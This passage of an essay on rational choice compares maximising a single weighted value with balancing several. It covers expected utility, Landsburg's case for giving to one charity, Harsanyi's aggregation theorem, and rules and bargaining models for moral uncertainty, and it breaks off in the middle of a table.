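# Maximising one value or balancing several: how a rational agent should handle competing values

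## What it means to maximise one value or to balance several

Most people care about several things that compete for the same money and time. The standard approach in decision theory, the study of rational choice in philosophy and economics, is to measure every option on a single scale and choose the one that scores highest. Rival approaches treat the competing values as parts of the person and give each part a share of the resources, a vote or a veto. The two kinds of approach can lead to very different spending.

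### One hundred dollars and two values

A woman has 100 dollars to spend. She wants to help her brother with his rent, and she wants piano lessons. Suppose that money does good in direct proportion to its amount, so that the hundredth dollar of rent helps as much as the first, and the same goes for lessons. She cares somewhat more about her brother, so she gives his rent a weight of 0.6 and her lessons a weight of 0.4. If she puts *x* dollars into rent, her weighted total is

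0.6*x* + 0.4(100 − *x*) = 40 + 0.2*x*.

Every dollar she moves from lessons to rent, from the first to the last, adds 0.2 to the total, so she should move all of them. The total is 60 if she spends everything on rent, 52 if she splits the money 60 to 40 in favour of rent, 50 if she halves it, and 40 if she spends it all on lessons. With equal weights, the total is 50 however she divides the money, so she has no reason to prefer any split. No pair of weights makes a compromise strictly best, because the total is always a straight line in *x*, and a straight line has its highest point at one end unless it is flat.

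A small change in the weights can also reverse the answer. Her brother gets everything at weights of 0.51 and 0.49 and nothing at 0.49 and 0.51, although she could hardly tell those two states of mind apart.

Many people would rather see her spend 60 dollars on rent and 40 on lessons. This is proportional division, in which each value gets a share of the resources equal to its weight. It scores 8 points below the maximum on the weighted sum, but whether that is a real loss depends on whether the weighted sum is the right measure.

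### Utility and the four axioms

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When she doesn't know which outcome an option will bring, she can average the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability. That average is the option's expected utility, and expected utility maximisation means choosing the option with the highest expected utility.

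The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it has utility 5, rain or shine. Leaving it at home has utility 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, for an expected utility of 4, so the walker should carry it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for carrying it, so the walker should leave it at home. Utilities therefore have to record how large the gaps between outcomes are, as well as their order. Only their zero point and the size of their unit can be changed freely, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

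In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person's preferences have this much structure if they meet four conditions, now known as the VNM axioms. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the same encyclopedia's entry on rivals to the theory, states the axioms for lotteries, which are options that lead to outcomes with given probabilities.

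- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Offered Rome or Oslo, she can rank them, or she truly doesn't mind.
- Transitivity: her rankings chain together. If she prefers Rome to Oslo and Oslo to staying at home, she prefers Rome to staying at home.
- Continuity: between a better and a worse option there is always a gamble that matches the middle one. Some chance of Rome, with home as the alternative, is exactly as good to her as Oslo for certain.
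- Independence: mixing the same third prospect into two options does not change which one she prefers. If she prefers Rome to Oslo, she prefers a coin toss between Rome and home to a coin toss between Oslo and home.

An agent who meets all four conditions chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, and an observer can work out her utilities from her choices. For example, the observer can assign Rome a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between Oslo for certain and a 70 per cent chance of Rome, with home otherwise, then Oslo has a utility of 0.7.

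The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that people who break them can end up paying for nothing. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* covers the argument for transitivity in its chapter *Risk*. Someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with C, she pays a penny to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C, so she has C again and is three pence poorer. Schwarz points out that this version fails, because a person who foresaw all the offers would take B and stop there. But he also gives a different series of offers that leaves the same person, even with full foresight, with A minus a penny when she could have kept A for free. He adds that almost anyone who violates the axioms faces similar trouble.

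That has not ended the dispute. *On The Independence Axiom* treats the other three axioms as relatively uncontroversial and focuses on independence, which some critics reject on grounds of fairness. Completeness is more controversial than this suggests, since a number of philosophers think that a person can lack a ranking between, say, a career as a soldier and one as a priest.

### Where the weighted sum comes from

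The four axioms alone do not require the woman to spend everything on rent. Her utility function could peak at the 60–40 split and still satisfy all four. The axioms do rule out strictly preferring a coin toss between two outcomes to each of those outcomes. The all-or-nothing result also required assuming that her values can be added together and that each increases linearly with money.

Adding up scores for several values can count the same value more than once. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a tenant comparing a small central flat at £800 a month with a larger suburban one at £600. The tenant scores each flat on location, size and cost and adds the scores, and the suburban flat wins by 0 to −2. If the tenant also lists "short commute" and "can get up later" as separate points, the central flat wins by 0 to −2, because the longer list counts location three times.

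Adding values is legitimate when the agent's preferences are strongly separable. This means that when two options differ in some respects and agree in the rest, the agent's preference between them does not depend on what the shared features are. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that when at least three attributes matter, complete and transitive preferences have an additive representation exactly when they are strongly separable (setting aside a technical condition for very large sets of options).

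A preference for equality violates this condition. Schwarz imagines someone who cares about her own pleasure and that of three friends, and who likes everyone to have the same amount. She prefers levels of (2, 2, 2, 2) to (2, 2, 2, 8), and (8, 8, 8, 8) to (8, 8, 8, 2). Whether she prefers the fourth person to have 2 or 8 depends on what the others have, so no sum of separate scores can reproduce her ranking.

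Someone who wants balance for its own sake can give up additivity and still maximise expected utility, with balance included in her utility function. More radically, she can give up independence instead. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi restricts the first option when the parts have expected-utility preferences of their own and the whole must respect whatever they all agree on.

### Two reasons to spread the money

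Value usually doesn't grow in proportion to quantity. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that each further unit of money is worth less to a person the more she already has. He thought it sensible for a rich man, but not a pauper, to pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, and it applies to causes and hobbies as well as money.

Let the woman's money come in five 20-dollar notes, and let each further note do less good than the one before:

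| Note | Added value if spent on rent | Added value if spent on lessons |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 7 |
| Second | 8 | 5 |
| Third | 6 | 3 |
| Fourth | 4 | 1 |
| Fifth | 2 | 0 |

A maximiser spends each 20-dollar note where it adds the most value. Her five notes add 10, 8, 7, 6 and 5, for a total of 36, with 60 dollars going to rent and 40 to lessons. Putting everything into rent would have yielded 30. The last note spent on rent adds 6 and the last on lessons adds 5, while another note would add only 4 to rent or 3 to lessons, so moving a note from one to the other would lower the total. If she could divide the money into smaller units, she would adjust the split until the last dollar added equal value in both places, which economists call equalising marginal value.

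She has reached a 60–40 split without believing that she must spend any set share on the piano. Another woman might spend the same amounts because she thinks a value with 40 per cent of the weight should get 40 per cent of the money. An onlooker who saw only one purchase couldn't tell the two women apart. Suppose an aunt then pays the first 40 dollars of the rent. For the first woman, who is maximising, the next note spent on rent now adds only 6. Her best five notes add 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3, so she now spends 40 dollars on rent and 60 on lessons. The woman who believes in shares still spends 60 on rent, unless she decides to count her aunt's money towards her brother's share.

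"Maximise or balance" is a slightly misleading way to put the choice, because proportional division maximises something too. Go back to values that grow in a straight line, and multiply where the first calculation added:

*x*^0.6 × (100 − *x*)^0.4.

This product is zero at both ends, where one value gets no money, and it peaks at *x* = 60. Economists know the formula from bargaining theory.

The product and the sum respond differently to a change of units. Suppose she doubles the number she attaches to each dollar of piano lessons. In the sum, this turns 0.4 into 0.8, and all the money moves to the piano. In the product, it multiplies every total by the same factor, so the split stays at 60–40. This is an advantage if the units were arbitrary, as they often are when someone compares family with music. It seems much worse if the doubling is real. If the piano teacher halves her price, each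 dollar buys twice as much music, but the believer in shares still spends 40 dollars, whereas a maximiser would take the lower price into account.

### What a part is, and what its weight means

People described minds as divided long before they studied decisions. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates splits the soul into reason, spirit and appetite, partly because a thirsty man can long to drink and be opposed to drinking at the same time (Singpurwalla, *The Tripartite Theory of Motivation in Plato's Republic*). The computer scientist Marvin Minsky pictured the mind as a great many "agents", each about as simple as a subroutine in a computer program (Singh, 2003, *Examining the Society of Mind*).

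These accounts describe how minds work, and even a true one could leave open how a rational agent should choose. MIT's *Glossary of Terms* from Minsky's book includes a "Principle of Non-Compromise", under which an agent whose subordinates stay in conflict for long loses control to its competitors. If people are like that, a woman torn between paying rent and buying a piano may well end up watching television, but it doesn't follow that splitting the money would have been unwise. Conversely, expected utility theory often predicts real choices badly, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this does not settle whether people should follow it.

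For advice on choosing, "part" can mean three different things, and a weight of 0.6 changes its meaning with each.

A part can be one of a person's desires, such as the wish for piano lessons. Its weight measures how much she cares about it, and she can find that weight by asking what she would trade, for example how many square metres of flat she would give up for a shorter commute, or how many lessons for a month of her brother's rent. A single set of preferences, her own, covers both sides of the trade. If she gives up the lessons entirely, she may be sorry, but she has wronged nobody.

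A part can also be a moral theory that someone thinks may be true. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral theory is right rather than about the facts. The weight is then her credence in the theory, a degree of belief from 0 to 1, which a good argument can change without changing her desires. She also needs to know each option's choiceworthiness, or how strongly each theory supports it. If she can compare choiceworthiness across theories, a theory with credence 0.4 outweighs one with credence 0.6 whenever more than 1.5 times as much is at stake according to the first theory as according to the second.

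Finally, a part can be a formerly separate agent, such as one of two firms that have merged or one half of a couple that has pooled its savings. The two sides then set the weights by agreement. The weights depend on what each side could have had alone, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point, and a side that expects to get nothing can refuse to join. The two sides' utilities are also harder to compare. When utility measures one person's preferences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, no single set of preferences covers both Alice and Bob, and treating her 10 as equal to his is like equating an A in differential equations with an A in basket weaving. The pair must therefore agree on an exchange rate between their scales before they can maximise a weighted sum. If each side's utility rises in a straight line with the money it receives, that rate decides who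 gets all the money.

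## A small donor choosing one charity: the argument for maximising a single value

Most people who give to charity divide their money among several charities. The economist Steven Landsburg (1997), in *Giving your all*, argued that a donor who cares only about the people she helps should give everything to one charity. Suppose she sends 100 dollars to the aid agency CARE and then considers sending another 100 to the American Cancer Society. She chose CARE first because she judged that it would do more good with 100 dollars. Her gift has hardly reduced the number of starving children, so CARE should still be the better choice for the second cheque, and for the third.

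Landsburg accepts variety in other parts of life. Two hours of golf meet much of a person's need for exercise, so a film may then be worth more to her than a third hour of golf. But an ordinary donor's gift is too small to reduce world hunger enough to make another cause the better choice for her next donation.

Landsburg also offers a test. Suppose a donor plans to give 100 dollars to CARE today and 100 to the Cancer Society tomorrow, and a stranger tells her that he is giving 100 to CARE today. Few donors would respond by skipping CARE and giving to the Cancer Society right away. But CARE can do as much with his money as with hers, so if his gift doesn't make the Cancer Society the better choice, her own gift to CARE doesn't either. He concludes that people who split their gifts partly want the satisfaction of having supported many good causes.

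### The derivation and its conditions

Let *x*, *y* and *z* be the money that three charities already have, and let *U* be the donor's utility function over those totals. She has a fixed sum to divide into gifts of Δ*x*, Δ*y* and Δ*z*. If the gifts are small, then approximately

*U*(*x* + Δ*x*, *y* + Δ*y*, *z* + Δ*z*) = *U*(*x*, *y*, *z*) + *a*Δ*x* + *b*Δ*y* + *c*Δ*z*,

where *a*, *b* and *c* are the amounts of good that one more dollar would do at each charity (the partial derivatives of *U*). She can't change the first term on the right. The rest is a straight-line sum, so she should put all her money where the multiplier is largest. *The one charity theorem*, an informal proof for any number of charities, adds that an exact tie for first place is overwhelmingly unlikely. Doubts about how well a charity works, or about her own preferences, go into *U* and leave the result standing.

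The argument also holds when *U* isn't a sum of separate scores. For example, the donor may want the world's spending on hunger and cancer to be balanced. She should still give everything to whichever cause is further behind, because her 100 dollars won't close the gap.

A donor is small, in the sense that matters here, if their gift is too small to change which charity does the most good per dollar. Suppose a hunger charity does 1 unit of good per dollar, and that this rate falls by 0.01 for every further 10,000 dollars it receives. A cancer charity does 0.95 units per dollar. After a gift of 100 dollars, the hunger charity still does 0.9999 units per dollar. It stays ahead until it has received 50,000 dollars, so only someone with more than that to give has a reason to split their donation.

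Landsburg's own condition was that the gift be small relative to the charity's existing funds. *On charities and linear utility*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this doesn't follow from the mathematics. The argument depends on how fast a charity's effectiveness changes as the money comes in, and a large endowment is only a rough sign that effectiveness changes slowly. A commenter on the post suggested the test used in the hunger example, that the drop in the best charity's effectiveness has to be smaller than its lead over the second best.

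The post also gives two cases in which the argument fails for a donor with only 100 dollars. In one, a charity buys food for a hungry region and another delivers it, and their budgets match exactly. Giving another 100 dollars to either would do little, while giving 50 to each gets more food to people. In the other case, one charity's next 50 dollars in donations will be matched, and a rival is 1.5 times as effective as that charity is without matching. If a matched dollar counts double, giving the first charity everything produces 100 + 50 = 150 units, giving the rival everything also produces 150, and giving 50 to each produces 100 + 75 = 175.

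Such thresholds matter only if the donor can tell when one is near. Someone who backs a crowdfunding project usually doesn't know how much other people will give, and *The one charity theorem* points out that this uncertainty makes the expected benefit of a gift rise gradually with its size instead of jumping at the threshold. *Philanthropic diversification* lists more common exceptions: very large gifts, very small charities, and crowds of donors who all pick the same charity at once. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, likewise finds that the best reasons for splitting apply to large grant-making institutions more than to typical individuals.

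The journalist Felix Salmon, in *On giving to charity*, instead challenged the assumption that a donor's budget is fixed. He gives to public radio without thinking it a better cause than starving children, and says it would go off the air if everyone followed Landsburg's advice. He also imagines that an earthquake hits Honduras after he has given his year's 1,000 dollars to cancer research, and says he would find another 500 dollars to give. I think he is right that gifts to one cause need not reduce gifts to another. But his argument is about how much people give, and it leaves open how they should divide that sum. A maximiser can respond to an earthquake too.

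Risk can give a donor a stronger reason to split her money. Suppose two charities each run a project with an independent, even chance of failing, and 100 dollars spent on a successful project helps ten people. A donor who gives 100 dollars to one project helps ten people or nobody, with equal chances. If she splits the money equally, the chance of helping nobody falls to a quarter, while the average stays at five people. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, shows that an aversion to risk, or to gambles with unknown probabilities, can be a good reason to split. A donor with either attitude might split even if one project were slightly better on average.

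Snowden replies that people may be cautious on their own behalf, but should maximise expected welfare when the stakes belong to others. Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity* argues instead that a single donor needn't spread her gifts, even though the world's set of charities should be diverse. This seems to me to answer much of the worry. Thousands of projects go ahead whatever she does, so splitting 100 dollars mainly changes the risk that her own gift achieves nothing, and barely changes the risk to the people who need help.

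### Harsanyi's theorem

Landsburg's argument depends on the donor being small. A person dividing her whole income, or her whole life, among her values is not small in relation to them, so she needs another reason to add them up. The best-known one comes from Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Harsanyi wrote about a society of individuals, but the same mathematics applies to an agent made up of parts.

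The theorem assumes that each part has preferences over lotteries that satisfy the VNM axioms, that the whole does too, and that the whole respects unanimous agreement among the parts. It follows that the utility of the whole is a weighted sum of the utilities of the parts. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, separates the grades of unanimity:

- If the whole is indifferent whenever every part is indifferent, its utility is a weighted sum, though some of the weights may be negative.
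- If the whole also ranks one option at least as high as another whenever every part does, no weight is negative.
- If the whole also prefers every Pareto improvement, which makes at least one part better off and none worse off, every weight is positive.

The weights are unique, apart from a common scaling factor, if for each part there is some choice that matters to that part alone.

Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes, and later authors supplied sound ones. The easiest to follow is in Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (2025), which uses the example of dividing fruit between Ann and Bob. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each one's utility runs from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. Let Ann's utility for an apple be 0.8 and Bob's for a strawberry be 0.5. The pair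 as a whole also needs a scale, from 0 for two coconuts to 1 for two bananas. Suppose that on this scale the outcome where Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut is worth 0.6, and the reverse is worth 0.4. How much is the outcome where Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry worth?

In the first outcome, Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a coconut. Ann is indifferent between the apple and an 80 per cent chance of a banana (with a coconut otherwise), and Bob gets his coconut in any case. Since both are indifferent to the exchange, it doesn't change the overall value, and the outcome is worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

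The next step compares two coin tosses. In the "together" toss, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives each of them a coconut. In the "apart" toss, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple in both tosses, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry in both, so each of them is indifferent between the tosses, and the tosses must be equally good overall. The apart toss is worth half of 0.48 plus half of 0.2, which is 0.34. The together toss must also be worth 0.34, and since two coconuts are worth nothing, the apple and strawberry together must be worth 0.68, which is the weighted sum 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5.

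Someone who favours balance should object to the step involving the coin tosses. Ann and Bob win or lose together in the together toss, while one of them always loses in the apart toss. An agent who wants her parts to fare alike could care about that difference, but unanimity rules this out because neither Ann nor Bob cares about it.

The same restriction rules out multiplying the parts' utilities, the method that favoured a compromise over the rent and the piano. Suppose Ann and Bob each value a pear at 0.5, and each is indifferent between a pear for certain and a coin toss that gives one of them a banana and the other a coconut. Two pears have a product of 0.25. Either result of the toss gives one person a utility of 1 and the other 0, so its product is 0. If the whole multiplies first and then averages over the toss, it values the toss at 0 and strictly prefers the pears, although both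 parts are indifferent. If it averages first and then multiplies, it values the toss at 0.25 and prefers tossing the coin to either of its results, which independence forbids.

There are several ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention philosophers who accept unanimity about final outcomes but reject it for gambles, and others who reject independence. However, *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if the violations of unanimity are small, the overall rule remains nearly linear.

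Mongin and Pivato (2018) raise a different objection, that the theorem extends badly to Leonard Savage's version of expected utility. Most economists treat this version as standard, and in it each person supplies her own probabilities. Two parts of an agent that disagree about the facts may both favour a bet because each expects to win it, and it is hard to see why the agent as a whole should respect that kind of agreement.

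Someone who accepts every assumption may still divide her money between charities, because the utilities in the sum can have diminishing returns. The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Ann's 0.6 was a judgement, made at the start, about what a banana for Ann is worth when Bob gets a coconut.

### Three rules for moral uncertainty

When an agent combines moral theories in a weighted sum, the natural weight for each theory is the agent's credence in it. Philosophers dispute whether credences should be used this way, and two simpler rules don't use a sum.

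Under My Favourite Theory, an agent does whatever is best according to the theory in which she has the most credence. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, point out that this can violate even a very weak form of unanimity. Suppose a theory with 60 per cent credence permits both of two acts, and a theory with 40 per cent permits only the first. Only the second act could be wrong, yet the rule allows either. The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman avoid this by having the agent use her second-favourite theory to break ties in her favourite.

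A deeper problem is how to count theories. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who could kill one person to save ten. She has 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which supports the killing, and 40 per cent in a rival view, which opposes it. If she follows her favourite theory, she should kill. Then she learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each 30 per cent. Both versions support the killing, but the rival view is now her favourite theory, so following her favourite theory now means not killing.

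Gustafsson and Torpman answer that two versions count as one theory only if the donor is certain they will never conflict in any choice she faces. MacAskill and colleagues reply that, if theories are counted this way, most people will have only a tiny credence in their favourite theory. Someone could have 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in each of 98 versions of a view that gives priority to the worse off, and she would have to follow utilitarianism even where it conflicts with all 98.

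My Favourite Option avoids the counting problem. Under this rule, the agent chooses the option that is most likely to be best, adding up her credence in all the theories that rank it first. In the last example, the 98 versions together have 98 per cent of her credence, so she chooses the option they favour.

The third rule is Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness, or MEC. It multiplies an option's choiceworthiness according to each theory by the credence in that theory, and adds up the results. The philosopher Harry Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, compares the rules on what philosophers call a Jackson case, after an example by Frank Jackson. An agent has credence 0.51 in theory T1 and 0.49 in T2, and three options:

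| Option | Choiceworthiness on T1 | Choiceworthiness on T2 | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −10 | 0.2 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| C | −10 | 10 | −0.2 |

My Favourite Theory selects A, because T1 is slightly more credible. My Favourite Option also selects A, which has a 0.51 chance of being best, against 0.49 for C and zero for B. MEC selects B by a wide margin, and most people would agree. Choosing A means accepting a 49 per cent chance of doing something terrible to gain one extra point. The agent can therefore be right to choose B even when certain that it is not the best option.

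This hedge differs from splitting the donation, though the two are easy to confuse. MEC selects B because B is good according to both theories. Suppose instead that B is unavailable, and that A and C are charities whose choiceworthiness rises linearly with the money they receive. Giving half the money to each scores 0 and giving it all to A scores 0.2, so under MEC the donor gives everything to A.

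The main positive argument for MEC is that moral uncertainty should be treated like any other kind. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who won't eat any animal that is a person, but is unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens experience, or moral, about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to work hard to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems absurd.

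Expected values can make sense here even though moral truths, if there are any, hold necessarily. The thousandth digit of pi is also a necessary truth, yet someone who hasn't worked it out can sensibly pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is a 7.

### Exchange rates, fanaticism and variance

MEC needs a common unit. The table treats ten points on T1 as equal in importance to ten points on T2, but neither theory provides that exchange rate. A very rough rate is enough here, because B scores highest as long as one T2 point is worth between about an eighteenth of a T1 point and 20 T1 points. If it is worth 100, C scores 484.9 and B scores 445.6, so MEC no longer favours the hedge.

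Some philosophers think that no exchange rates between values exist. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the example of Rebecca, who is evenly split between thinking that a good life consists in pleasure and thinking that it consists in self-realisation. She can have a life of pure pleasure, a life of pure self-realisation, or a life with all the pleasure of the first except one cocktail and all the self-realisation of the second except one morning's contemplation. Almost everyone would advise the third, and they infer that people can compare even these two values when the case is extreme enough. This inference is less secure than the advice, because Rebecca could choose the third life without any exchange rate, on the ground that it is nearly the best on either theory.

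When stakes are comparable across theories, a theory the agent almost entirely disbelieves can determine the choice if its stakes are high enough. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. For example, Lloyd's case could include a third theory, with a credence of one in a thousand, on which C is worth 100,000 and the other options are worth nothing. With the other credences reduced slightly to make room, B scores about 9 and C about 99.8, so the agent would choose C.

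Brian Weatherson has complained that arguments of this kind resemble Pascal's wager, because anyone who admits a non-zero chance that the speaker is right must then do what the speaker says. MacAskill and colleagues agree that this would be too easy, and answer with a rough calculation about Peter Singer's claim that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the poor. They cite a cost of 3,200 dollars to save a child's life, and think it would be wrong to keep that sum if spending it gave a drowning child even a one-in-ten chance of rescue. So failing to give if Singer is right is at least ten times as bad as giving if he is wrong, and a credence of 0.1 in his view is enough to make giving the appropriate choice. They are less sure that keeping the money would be wrong if the chance of rescue were one in a hundred, so someone with less than 1 per cent credence in Singer's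 view may be able to keep it.

The calculation shows that a theory held with small credence doesn't automatically determine the choice. But it works because ordinary intuition limits the stakes, and a theory with astronomical stakes has no such limit. MacAskill and colleagues can still reply that expected utility maximisers face the same problem under factual uncertainty, with tiny chances of enormous payoffs. They think whatever correction is right there should apply to moral theories too. The problem would then not be a special objection to MEC, but the correction remains unspecified.

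Another repair is to put every theory on the same scale before averaging. For each theory, we subtract the mean of its scores for the available options from each score, then divide by their standard deviation. This gives every theory a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1, so a theory can't gain influence by using bigger numbers. In the fanatical version of Lloyd's case, the 100,000 shrinks to about 1.4, which barely affects the average at a credence of one in a thousand. B wins again, with an average of about 0.65, compared with about −0.30 for A and −0.35 for C.

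The drawback is that an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose T1, with credence 0.55, scores option A at 10 and B at 0, while T2, with credence 0.45, scores A at 0 and B at 10. After normalisation, A wins by 0.1 to −0.1. Then add a third option, D, which T1 scores at −90 and T2 at 5. D widens T1's range of scores so much that, after normalisation, T1's gap between A and B nearly disappears. The totals become −0.10 for A, 0.88 for B and −0.77 for D, so adding D changes the choice from A to B even though D itself comes last.

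MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge and accept that the account they defend can produce rankings that are not transitive across different sets of options. They also recommend putting theories on a common scale in this way only when the theories' stakes can't be meaningfully compared. If a theory's enormous stakes can be compared with those of other theories, it keeps its full weight.

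## A donor split between two moral theories: dividing the budget by credence

An investment banker plans to give away most of her lifetime earnings. She has 60 per cent credence in a moral theory that ranks global health charities as by far the best use of the money, followed by climate charities, which protect future generations. She has 40 per cent credence in a theory that reverses this order. The two theories agree about everything else in her life, and she knows exactly what each charity would achieve, so her uncertainty is purely moral. Lloyd calls this case Distribution, and his intuition is that she should give 60 per cent of the money to health charities and 40 per cent to climate charities.

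My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option both give health everything, because the health theory is her favourite and health is the option most likely to be best. To apply MEC, which maximises expected choiceworthiness, Lloyd supposes that a dollar for health does five times as much good as a dollar for the future if the health theory is true, and the reverse if the future theory is true. If *h* per cent of the money goes to health, the choiceworthiness of her giving is 5*h* + (100 − *h*) = 100 + 4*h* on the health theory and *h* + 5(100 − *h*) = 500 − 4*h* on the future theory. Weighting each by its credence gives

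0.6(100 + 4*h*) + 0.4(500 − 4*h*) = 260 + 0.8*h*.

The total is 340 if health gets everything, 308 at a 60–40 split and 260 if the future gets everything, so a donor following MEC gives all the money to health. If, on the future theory, a dollar for the future did more than seven times as much good as a dollar for health, the donor would give all the money to the future.

### Bargaining between theories

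Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, imagine a representative for each theory and let the representatives bargain over what the agent will do. With two theories, the agent should choose the option *a* that maximises

(*u*₁(*a*) − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂(*a*) − *d*₂)^*p*₂.

This is the asymmetric Nash bargaining solution. Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the theories' utility functions, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the agent's credences, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the utilities at the disagreement point, the outcome if bargaining fails. Each bracket is one theory's gain from agreement, and an option qualifies only if it leaves neither theory worse off than disagreement would.

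The formula needs no exchange rate between theories, because changing the units doesn't change which option has the highest product. It also avoids the counting problem that My Favourite Theory faced. If the agent splits a 60 per cent credence evenly between two copies of the same theory, the product stays the same, because *x*^0.3 × *x*^0.3 = *x*^0.6.

The disagreement point is harder to fix. A trade union and an employer know roughly what will happen if they fail to agree, but moral theories can't go on strike. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest picking whichever disagreement point makes the whole approach give satisfactory answers, and they offer several candidates:

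- Random dictator: a lottery decides which theory gets its way, and each theory's chance of winning equals the agent's credence in it.
- Anti-utopia: each theory gets the worst result it could get from the available options, even if no single option is worst for all of them.
- An outside default, such as doing nothing.

In Distribution, the random dictator and anti-utopia points both lead to a 60–40 split if each theory's utility is linear in money. With anti-utopia, the agent maximises *h*^0.6 × (100 − *h*)^0.4, the same product used to divide the money between rent and piano lessons, which peaks at *h* = 60. With the random dictator, health would receive 60 per cent of the money on average, so its representative won't accept less. The future's representative likewise won't accept less than 40 per cent, so 60–40 is the only possible agreement.

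### When one theory dislikes risk

Lloyd then changes only the health theory's utility, making it the square root of health's share of the budget, √(*h*/100). The future theory's utility is still linear, at 1 − *h*/100. On the health theory, giving health 36 per cent of the budget for certain is now as good as a 60 per cent chance of giving it the whole budget, because √0.36 = 0.6.

Under the random dictator, the health representative will therefore accept any share from 36 per cent upwards. The future's representative still accepts anything up to 60. The formula chooses between those limits by maximising

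(√(*h*/100) − 0.6)^0.6 × (0.6 − *h*/100)^0.4,

which peaks at 49.9 per cent for health. Health loses about ten points of the budget because its representative fears a lottery that nobody is going to hold. With anti-utopia, health loses even more. Lloyd puts the answer at a half there too, but the product is then (*h*/100)^0.3 × (1 − *h*/100)^0.4, and it peaks at three-sevenths, or about 43 per cent.

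Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should affect its share of the banker's money. His objection is persuasive if the square root reflects only caution. But the same curve could mean that later dollars do less good for health, in which case a maximiser would also split the money. If both theories' utilities run from 0 to 1, MEC gives health about 56 per cent.

He also objects that the formula works only for theories that satisfy the VNM axioms. That excludes any theory that gives extra weight to the worst possible outcome, and perhaps some forms of deontology, which holds that certain acts are wrong whatever their results. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit this is awkward, but say that MEC has the same limitation.

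### Lotteries, bad options and the size of a decision

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object that, if both theories are linear in money, the Nash formula ranks a 60–40 split of the budget equally with a lottery that gives health a 60 per cent chance of the whole budget. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the lottery. If they are right, the formula supports splitting for a different reason from the one these people have.

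The problem is that the formula penalises inequality between theories but not factual risk. Maximising the product is equivalent to maximising the sum of the logarithms of the theories' expected gains, each multiplied by the theory's credence. A logarithm rises more and more slowly, so the formula favours more equal gains. But it averages over factual risks before taking the logarithm, so it doesn't penalise a gamble that gives each theory everything or nothing. Greaves adds, in the slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, that the urge to hedge is just as strong when people are unsure of the facts, and the formula gives no support to hedging there.

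The slides also describe how the formula fails when the agent has some small credence in a theory that values all outcomes equally. That theory's representative can never gain from any agreement, so one factor in the product is always zero and the formula can hardly distinguish between the options.

An option that nobody should choose can also affect the result. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, a grant-maker called Abdullah is torn between two kinds of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. He has four applications:

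| Proposal | Value if all animals count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease of humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals for migraine research | −50 | 0 |

Suppose his credences are equal and the disagreement point is anti-utopia. If he calculates it from the first three proposals, it is (10, 0) and disease eradication wins. If he includes the rat experiments, it is (−50, 0) and cash wins by 60 × 10 = 600 to 65 × 9 = 585. Including them weakens the animals' representative, even though both theories rank them below disease eradication. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt can avoid this by ignoring any option that another beats on one theory and at least matches on the other. They point out that versions of MEC that put theories on a common scale can do the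 same. This would also exclude option D in the earlier example of normalised scores, since B was better than D on both theories.

The objection they take most seriously concerns how widely to draw the decision. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. In each cell of this table, the utilitarian value comes first:

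| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
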